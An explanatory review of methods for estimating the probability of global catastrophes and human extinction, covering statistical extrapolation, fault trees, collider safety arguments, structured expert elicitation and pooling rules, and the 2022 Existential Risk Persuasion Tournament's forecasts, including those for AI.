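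The doomsday argument draws a much bolder conclusion from how long humanity has survived. In Richard Gott's version, people today have no reason to think they live at a special point in human history, so there is a 2.5% chance that they live in its last 2.5%. If the 200,000 years so far make up the other 97.5%, about 5,100 years remain, so humanity has a 2.5% chance of ending within that time. Beard and colleagues also cite a version that gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century. The argument uses no information about weapons, diseases or asteroids, and they think it is useful at most as a starting point to revise once there is evidence.

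### Projecting from small disasters to large ones

Where smaller disasters have happened, researchers can fit a curve to their sizes and extend it past the worst one on record. The resulting estimate depends mostly on which curve they choose. Among the estimates that Beard and colleagues reviewed, two were based on a power law, one for solar flares and one for deaths from biological attacks. An estimate for influenza pandemics was based on an exponential distribution.

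In a simple power law, an event ten times as large is ten times as rare. In an exponential distribution, every additional million deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor, so the probability of a huge event falls far more quickly. Suppose that every event in a record killed at least one million people, and that one in ten killed more than ten million. Both distributions can fit that record, but the power law gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the next event will kill more than a billion people, while the exponential distribution gives 1 in 10¹¹¹. No plausible amount of data on ordinary disasters would make the second number trustworthy, because a slightly heavier tail would raise it enormously.

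Power laws are heavy-tailed, so a few extreme events can account for most of the harm. If deaths follow the power law in this example, up to a ceiling of eight billion, half of all events kill fewer than two million people. The average toll is about ten million, but it would be infinite without the ceiling. Only 1% of events kill more than 100 million people, but these events account for 54% of expected deaths. A record of 30 events has a 74% chance of containing none of them, so the average of past disasters will usually be too low. Discarding a single extreme case as an outlier makes the error worse.

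The fitted curve can be very uncertain even with good measurements. Jeffrey Love compared his own estimate of the probability of severe geomagnetic storms with an earlier one by Pete Riley. According to Beard and colleagues, he concluded that the probability lies "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

### Fault trees and event trees

If an event has no precedent but its causes do, an analyst can break it into parts. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the failures that could produce it. At an "and" gate, all the failures below must happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. At an "or" gate, any one of the failures is enough. An event tree runs forwards from an initial accident, through each safeguard, to the possible outcomes.

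Take a laboratory that works with a dangerous pathogen. A worker could catch it through a bench accident or through a ventilation fault, each with a probability of 1% a year. The chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. An outbreak also requires that the laboratory fails to isolate the worker *and* that health officials fail to trace the worker's contacts. Each of these safeguards fails 10% of the time. If all the failures are independent, the annual probability of an outbreak is

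0.0199 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0002, or about 1 in 5,000

Now suppose that both safeguards rely on the same diagnostic test, and that in 5% of cases the test misses the infection and both fail together. In the other 95%, each fails independently about 5.3% of the time, so each still has an overall failure rate of 10%. An auditor who checked the safeguards separately would notice nothing wrong. But the chance that both fail is now

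0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

instead of 0.01. The annual probability of an outbreak rises to about 1 in 950, and the risk over a century from 2% to 10%. Adding a third safeguard that used the same test would not help much. Replacing the test for one of them would.

A Bayesian network can include such links. The analyst would add the test as a separate node, with arrows to both safeguards and a table of how likely each safeguard is to fail when the test works and when it doesn't. The network can also update its probabilities. If isolation has failed, the probability that contact tracing will fail too rises from 10% to about 53%. Every fault tree has an equivalent Bayesian network, but a network needs many more conditional probabilities. With little data, the analyst has to guess them or ask experts, and the guesses can determine the result. When Beard and colleagues published their review,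 nobody had yet used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly.

Researchers can use the same simple model and still reach very different estimates. Two teams modelled the pandemic risk from experiments that alter influenza viruses as an infection in a laboratory followed by a failure of biosecurity. Beard and colleagues report that the teams' results were more than seven orders of magnitude apart. The model's structure does, however, let critics see which input they disagree about.

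According to GCRI's *Risk & Decision Analysis*, the institute has used risk analysis mainly on nuclear war and AI, and quantifies a risk only where it thinks there is a rigorous enough basis. Baum warns against ending a tree at the initial event, because that event may not lead to a global catastrophe. If a war has a 1% chance of starting each year and one such war in twenty would destroy civilisation, the annual risk of that catastrophe is 0.05%. Many of the studies reviewed by Beard and colleagues estimated only the chance of a war, eruption or outbreak, and not whether the harm would cross the threshold.

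For climate change, pandemics and asteroids, researchers can sometimes adapt a large scientific model instead of building a small one. Beard and colleagues rate this approach highly when specialists use it. But most such models were not designed for catastrophes, so experts may disagree about whether an extreme result is a warning or a sign that the model has failed.

### When the argument itself is wrong

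All these methods give a probability that holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters so much for very small numbers. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

A safety report estimates only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this probability is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the probability of catastrophe. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

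For larger risks the correction hardly matters. It might change 10% to 10.001%.

Ord and colleagues divide mistakes in risk assessments into three kinds. The underlying theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The model may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The calculation itself may also contain errors. No good statistics exist on how common such errors are, so Ord and colleagues use rough substitutes. Hospitals make dose errors in about 1–2% of drug administrations, and one study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

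Risk researchers make such slips too. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (Ord among them) published a figure of 1 in 200 million for the chance of surviving 200,000 years at an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year. Their own formula gives *e*⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 485 million. The slip doesn't affect their conclusions.

A flawed argument can overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, the true probability could be much higher but only slightly lower. Ord and colleagues argue that their formula would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. There is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, they answer, and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take the one in a billion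 at face value, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

A bigger difficulty is estimating P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. The example uses an invented value for it, and the answer is directly proportional to that value. The true value could still be small, because a flaw in the argument that something is safe does not make it dangerous.

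### The safety of particle colliders

Physicists have considered three ways a particle collider could destroy the Earth: by creating a black hole that swallows it, by producing "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter on contact, or by tipping empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light. Their main reassurance is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, many at much higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars.

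Arnon Dar and two colleagues used this to put a bound of 2 in a billion per year of operation on the strange-matter risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. Multiplying that by an illustrative 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if the argument is wrong gives 3 in a million, or 1,500 times the published bound.

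*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argued that the Earth's survival might show only that its inhabitants had been lucky. The collider had by then run safely for five years, but that record alone ruled out only annual risks above about 45%. For black holes and strange matter, other planets and old stars provide evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. A change in the state of empty space is harder to assess, because nobody could see it coming, so Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once in a billion years. Since natural collisions that could cause one outnumber those in colliders by at least 1,000 to 1, they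 put the collider risk below one in a trillion a year.

Ord and colleagues treat this episode as proof that an important safety argument had a serious gap that experts missed. Thomas later argued that survival was good evidence all along, and that 13.7 billion years without a catastrophe support an average interval of at least 4.5 billion years between catastrophes, which is essentially the rule of three. Tegmark and Bostrom's method gives a minimum of only 2.5 billion years at the same level of confidence. Either the original reasoning was flawed or the correction was unnecessary, so capable people made a mistake somewhere, as Ord and colleagues would expect. But there is no sign that the mistake led anyone to underestimate the risk, since the repaired argument gave a lower upper bound than the Brookhaven safety report.

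The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN raised the black-hole question again. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it in 2008 with three arguments. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either need longer than the Earth's remaining lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

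Ord and colleagues praise this structure because if one argument fails, the next can still support the conclusion. Three independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, have a 1 in a billion chance of all being wrong. But arguments may share assumptions, like the two safeguards that used the same test. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a common error defeats all three, adding more arguments with the same weakness cannot bring the chance of total failure below 1 in 10,000.

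Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis of such cases. Nobody can be that confident in a chain of human reasoning, so the figure is an estimate of the risk if the physics is right, and is very little help to a court or government in judging the actual risk.

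Ord and colleagues preferred to ask what one would have to believe to accept the experiment. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the total probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and wanted further work before the collider ran. Many physicists would probably find 0.15% far too high for a disaster that requires several unsupported hypotheses to be true at once. There is no data on this probability, so more precise calculations within the original safety argument can't settle the disagreement. Independent checks could at least reduce the chance of a flaw, and Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess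 the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real.

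## Drawing probabilities out of experts and combining them

Where past records and models leave gaps, researchers have to use judgement. In the collider dispute, for example, no data could show how likely disaster was if the safety argument was wrong. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting such estimates. Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines it as seeking carefully reasoned judgements from experts about an uncertain quantity in their own field, often as probability distributions. He warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

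### Why a plain survey is weak

The quickest method is to send many experts a questionnaire and report the average answer, but the result depends heavily on who replies. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 experts are worried about a risk. If half of them reply but only a tenth of the other 800 do, the organiser receives 100 replies from worried experts and 80 from the rest. Worried experts then make up 56% of the replies, although they are only 20% of the experts invited. Inviting 10,000 experts instead would give the same 56% if the response rates stayed the same.

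Respondents may also have different events in mind, since "catastrophe" can mean a million deaths or two billion. They usually give no reasons, so nobody can correct a respondent who has misread the question or overlooked an important study. The organiser learns nothing about how well respondents judge probabilities. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, advise against mailed questionnaires for measuring uncertainty.

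The choice of summary statistic can change the reported estimate. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% but the median was around 15%.

### Delphi studies and the IDEA protocol

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator gives every expert the same precisely worded question, and each expert answers privately and gives reasons. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their own answers. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. The final report gives the median and spread of the group's final answers.

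Anonymity limits the influence of reputation, as it does in a horizon scan, and exchanging reasons can clear up misunderstandings. But experts may also move towards the group's view just because others hold it. Someone who starts at 10% and sees a median of 1% might go down to 3% without having learned anything about the risk. A well-run Delphi study doesn't require anyone to agree, though *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical study that used a rival method, describes Delphi as an attempt to eliminate uncertainty by forcing agreement. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of New Zealand bays, found that group work made experts more consistent but less certain.

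Beard and colleagues want researchers on existential risk to use Delphi and similar structured methods more widely. One of these is the IDEA protocol, which takes its name from its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and the background material, then gives a private first estimate.
2. Discuss: the facilitator shows everyone the anonymous estimates, and the group talks through the evidence and the reasons for any differences.
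3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second, final estimate.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, so the group never has to negotiate a number.

Under IDEA, experts usually give four numbers per question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the true value lies between the first two. Giving the extremes first is meant to stop experts from fixing on a best guess and then drawing a narrow range around it.

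Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to rescale their ranges before comparing them. If an expert gives a best estimate of 2%, a range of 1% to 5%, and 60% confidence in that range, the analyst can convert it to an 80% range by multiplying each endpoint's distance from the best estimate by 80/60, which gives about 0.7% to 6%. This method works badly for very small probabilities. An expert with a best estimate of 0.1%, a range of 0.01% to 1%, and 50% confidence would get a 90% range that starts below zero. The analyst can cut the range off at zero, but that implies the event might be impossible, which the expert never said. Rescaling on a logarithmic scale would avoid this problem.

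### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Before the real questions, each expert answers a set of test questions from their field, often ten to twenty, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, an expert usually gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

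Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. The calibration score compares the fraction of true answers in each bin, *s*ₖ, with the fraction that should be there, *p*ₖ. With *N* questions the mismatch is

*T* = 2*N* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

The score *C* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large as *T* by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means the answers fell where the expert said they would, and a score near 0 means luck is a very poor explanation for the misses.

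The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*ₖ is the share of this interval that a bin takes up, the score for one question is

*I* = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ)

and the analyst averages it over all the questions. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole interval scores zero. Each halving of the 90% range adds roughly 0.5 to 0.6 to the score.

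An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*. The table shows three invented experts who each answer 20 test questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Expert | True answers in the four bins | *C* | Typical 90% range | *I* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 10 to 90 | 0.04 | 39% |
| Fairly precise | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 30 to 70 | 0.55 | 61% |
| Overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 40 to 60 | 1.15 | 0.2% |

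The cautious expert is perfectly calibrated but gives such wide ranges that the second expert gets more weight. The third has the narrowest ranges, but half of the true answers fell outside them. Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores usually differ by much less, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration. The model also gives no weight to experts below a calibration cut-off, which the analyst sets to maximize the combined forecast's score.

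The World Health Organization used this model to estimate which foods cause which diseases. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* describes the procedure, which needed 72 experts on 134 panels. *Research Synthesis Methods in an Age of Globalized Risks* (2016) draws lessons from the same project and lists its difficulties, including the demands on experts' time and the problem of defining expertise worldwide.

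### Performance weights against equal weights

Cooke and colleagues examined 49 post-2006 studies, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the usual 5% level. A good reputation in a field is therefore a poor guide to whether someone's 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time.

Experts also seem to differ in lasting skill, not just by chance. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts who differed only by chance. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if experts had no lasting differences in skill.

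Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that forecasts combined using performance weights scored higher than those using equal weights in 32 of 33 studies, but they used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) also objects that tests like this score forecasts by calibration times information, which is the model's own formula for the weights.

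Colson and Cooke addressed the first objection by using 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 after Cooke and colleagues added more data. The performance-weighted forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones (an average score of 0.43 against 0.54) but considerably more informative.

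Earlier tests had been less favourable to performance weights. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that they beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later found no significant difference across 40 studies. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads exactly half the time. The two experts deserve equal weight, which gives a combined forecast of 50%. If one tail is left out of the record, the first expert looks four times as good, so the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, and this forecast is then scored on the omitted tail.

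Addressing the second objection requires a measure that the model doesn't reward, such as the distance between the forecast's median and the truth. Cooke and colleagues report that averaging the experts' best guesses gave errors 65% larger than performance weighting did, and 46% larger than combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights. These figures imply that equal weighting's errors were only about 13% larger than performance weighting's (1.65/1.46 ≈ 1.13). Most of the improvement over averaging best guesses came from asking experts for their uncertainty and combining whole distributions, which any study can do without test questions.

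The weights for a single panel can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Cooke also worked on both validation studies of his own model, so independent replication would be valuable.

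Calleo has found another weakness in the calibration formula, which treats the test questions as independent even though analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. One unexpected fall in oil prices could make an expert miss five related questions. In Calleo's simulations, the standard test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. So the three-quarters failure rate may overstate how many experts are poorly calibrated, although nobody has recalculated it for all 49 studies.

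### How the pooling rule changes the answer

An analyst who doesn't use performance weights still has to choose a formula for combining the estimates. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Their mean is 5.2% and their median is 1%. A third option, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 0.7%. To calculate it, the analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

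For an event that would kill two billion people, the same experts' probabilities give an expected toll of about 104 million deaths when combined with the mean and 13 million with the geometric mean of odds. The table shows how each rule's result changes when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer rises from 20% to 40% | Lowest answer falls from 0.01% to one in a million |
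|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.2% | 9.2% | 5.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.66% | 0.81% | 0.27% |

The mean is correct if exactly one of the five experts is right and each is equally likely to be that expert. It also suits a planner who cares about expected deaths and doesn't want to dismiss a minority warning. But one expert's estimate accounts for more than three quarters of the 5.2%, so if that expert is confused, the mean will be wrong.

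The median protects against one extreme answer in either direction. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median forecast in the 2022 forecasting tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. That is good evidence for using the median on ordinary questions, but the median can be very unstable when a panel is divided. If three experts say 0.01% and two say 20%, the median is 0.01%, and it jumps to 20% if one of the three switches to 20%.

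The geometric mean of odds treats a disagreement between 0.01% and 0.1% as about as important as one between 1% and 10%, which seems reasonable when experts differ by factors of ten. It also gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after the analyst combines their answers. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, the geometric mean of the odds doubles in either case, whereas the arithmetic mean gives 9.0% if the experts update first and 9.9% if the analyst combines first. Statisticians call a rule "externally Bayesian" if the order doesn't affect its result. The drawback of the geometric mean is that one expert who is very confident the risk is low can pull the result down, and a single answer of zero makes it zero.

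Colson and Cooke are wary of geometric pooling because it concentrates probability where experts agree. They point out that 1% and 99% have an arithmetic mean of 50% but a geometric mean of only about 10%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids this problem, because 1 to 99 and 99 to 1 average to even odds, or 50%. Colson and Cooke's broader worry about false confidence still applies when experts give ranges. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that neither believes. Averaging the two probability distributions would keep most of the probability on the experts' original ranges.

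Combining experts' distributions can also give a better central estimate than averaging their medians. In an elicitation for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but Cooke and colleagues report that the medians of the combined distributions were quite close to 200, whether or not the experts were weighted by performance.

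None of this identifies one correct rule for combining estimates of a catastrophe that no one can observe repeatedly. An assessor can at least choose the rule before seeing the estimates, and publish each estimate so that readers can try a different rule. When the rules give results as far apart as 5.2% and 0.7%, the gap is also worth reporting.

### Judging very small probabilities

Pooling can't remove an error that most of the experts share. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) notes that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events. Part of the reason may be that estimates can't go below zero. If the true probability is 0.1% and people err by about one percentage point either way, half will say 1.1% and the other half will say 0%. Their mean is 0.55%, more than five times too high, and a larger panel would give the same result.

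Experts in Cooke's studies tended to make the opposite mistake of giving ranges that left out too many true answers. People may therefore give too much probability to a rare event that someone has named and too little to surprises that nobody has mentioned. Scaling down every small probability would correct the first error but make the second one worse.

The format of the question can matter far more. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the 2022 tournament, asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction before 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. In another version, the institute asked for a "1 in X" answer and gave examples: a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median was then 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. The median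 for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million.

The experiment changed the answer format and added low examples at the same time. A percentage scale suggests whole numbers from 1 to 99, so the "1 in X" format may have made tiny answers easier to give. But the examples also provided anchors, numbers that people start from and don't move far enough away from. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader thought the examples had probably had more effect than the format. Testing each format with and without examples, in four groups, would separate the two effects.

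It is also unclear how far this applies to experts. An employee of the institute was surprised by the size of the effect but expected experts to be less susceptible, and said that low-probability forecasting was "very little studied". A critic replied that expertise in AI doesn't make anyone immune to anchoring, and that a much weaker effect would still matter. If a change of format lowered experts' answers by a factor of 1,000 instead of 750,000, a 2% risk would become 1 in 50,000. Until someone tests experts, this is a serious reason to doubt survey estimates of extinction risk, high or low.

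The order of questions could also anchor experts' answers. An expert who has just given 5% for a catastrophe may start from 5% when asked about extinction, and adjust too little. Organisers can check for this by varying the order between experts. They can also ask for the same probability in two formats and have the expert explain any contradiction.

Readers of the results have trouble with formats too. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for risks below 1%, but warns against comparing figures with different denominators. Some people see 1 in 700 as a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. Writing them as about 14 in 10,000 and 20 in 10,000 makes the comparison easy.

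### Testing experts on ordinary events

Cooke's model depends on test questions that resemble the real ones, and no such questions exist for global catastrophes. Analysts can instead ask a virologist about past outbreaks or a security specialist about recent wars. But the usual format tests experts' estimates only out to the 5th and 95th percentiles, whereas the probability at issue may be 0.1%.

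Asking experts directly about rare events wouldn't show much about whose estimates are better. Suppose one expert gives each of 20 independent events a 0.1% chance, and another gives each a 1% chance. Even if the second expert is right, there is an 82% chance that none of the events will happen, and both experts will then look very accurate although their estimates differ by a factor of ten. If each event has a 1% chance, it would take about 300 such questions to have a 95% chance of at least one event happening.

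The problem of unlike questions also arises in less extreme cases. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* weighted its experts by their answers about historical price changes, then asked them about prices after Britain left the European Union. Someone who knows how prices normally move might not know how they would move under a new trade regime, although past and future food prices have far more in common than a local outbreak and the collapse of civilisation.

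There is some evidence that skill at judging uncertainty doesn't transfer well from one kind of question to another. In an early experiment by Cooke's group, teachers at a technical training institution judged uncertainty better than their students on technical questions, but about equally well on questions outside their field. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters wouldn't have settled the disagreement about that risk.

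Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest reciprocal scoring as a partial substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes. Skilled forecasters predict one another's estimates, and the organisers reward them for how accurate those predictions are. This gives them a reason to think carefully about questions that nobody can check for decades. But forecasters who share a mistaken assumption could predict one another's estimates perfectly and still be wrong about the risk.

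Elicitation procedures from other fields don't solve this problem either. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that almost every choice of elicitation method has little empirical support, even in medicine. It recommends asking experts about quantities they might observe directly, which is seldom possible for a global catastrophe.

Morgan's review, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), distinguishes topics on which experts know enough to support a prediction from topics on which they don't. He describes a toxicologist who could not bring himself to give a probability distribution. Replacing such an expert with someone willing to give numbers would hide the fact that a specialist thought the evidence too thin. Organisers should therefore report how many experts declined to answer, and why.

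## Testing expert forecasts: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute combined several of these techniques in one large exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research first identified superforecasters, and the economist Ezra Karger had applied for funding a year earlier. Many people were then quoting the probabilities in Ord's *The Precipice*, which were one philosopher's personal estimates. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of a large group on these risks. They also wanted to see whether people who disagreed could persuade one another.

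### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran online from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute and Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI forecasts reverses these numbers, but it also lists answers from 88 superforecasters, so 89 must be the correct number of superforecasters.

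The superforecasters had earned that title by forecasting elections, prices and protests, usually no more than two years ahead. The experts came from universities, industry and think tanks. The organisers recruited more specialists in AI than in other fields because they had more questions about AI. About 30 AI experts and 13 nuclear experts answered the main questions on their own subjects.

The tournament had four stages:

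1. Each participant made private forecasts.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and could revise their answers.
3. The organisers merged the two kinds of team, and the members debated and revised again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts, and its members made their final revisions.

Every participant estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. "Extinction" included a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and together wrote more than five million words.

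The organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, to reward accurate short-run forecasts under a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. In a simple version, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast *f* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is *p* expects a penalty of

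*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The expected penalty is smallest when *f* = *p*. But this version gives people little reason to be careful about rare events. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.01 to the expected penalty, while saying 1% when it is 0.1% adds only 0.00008.

A bonus paid in 2100 would not motivate participants, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions, which rewarded participants for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The published risk figures are mostly the participants' own forecasts, which the organisers did not directly reward.

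Karger and his colleagues had tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public. They paid one group for accuracy, paid another for predicting superforecasters' answers, and gave a third no incentive. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. That is encouraging, but the questions were short-term and had known outcomes.

To encourage persuasion, the organisers also gave cash prizes to participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

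### What the two groups predicted

The table gives each group's median final estimate for 2100. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For a particular hazard, "experts" means specialists in that hazard.

| Cause | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
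| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | 0.8% | – | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | – | 1% | – | 0.0018% |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | – | 0.05% | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The biological figures come from a one-off survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that debating these questions could spread dangerous information. The institute and Hadshar list only the superforecasters' answers. According to Matt Clancy, the two groups also disagreed substantially about biological catastrophe. He used both sets of forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) to weigh the benefits of research against its dangers.

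*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. The ratios between their estimates were similar, however. The experts' estimate of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear weapons. The ratio matters more for calculating expected deaths.

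Dividing a group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure shows roughly how often it expects a catastrophe to end in extinction. For AI, the results are 25% for experts and 18% for superforecasters, so the two groups disagreed mainly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen. For nuclear weapons, the results are 7% and 2%, so they also disagreed about how bad a nuclear catastrophe would be. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this may reflect different views of nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause.

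The two groups gave almost identical estimates for asteroids and other non-human causes, the hazards with the best historical data. Karger takes the agreement as a sign that the experts don't exaggerate every small probability. But participants couldn't agree on a base rate for nuclear war. Many said zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki didn't kill 10% of humanity, while others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team found that such choices could change its estimate by a factor of ten or more.

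### Why the debate changed few minds

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the two groups would converge by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction. But Karger says that persuasion was "largely a wash".

The forecasts of extinction from AI did move closer together. The experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. That more than halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Dropouts may explain some of the change. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were more likely to leave, the median would have fallen without anyone changing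 their mind. Karger doubts that the dropouts affected the final figures much, since the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts.

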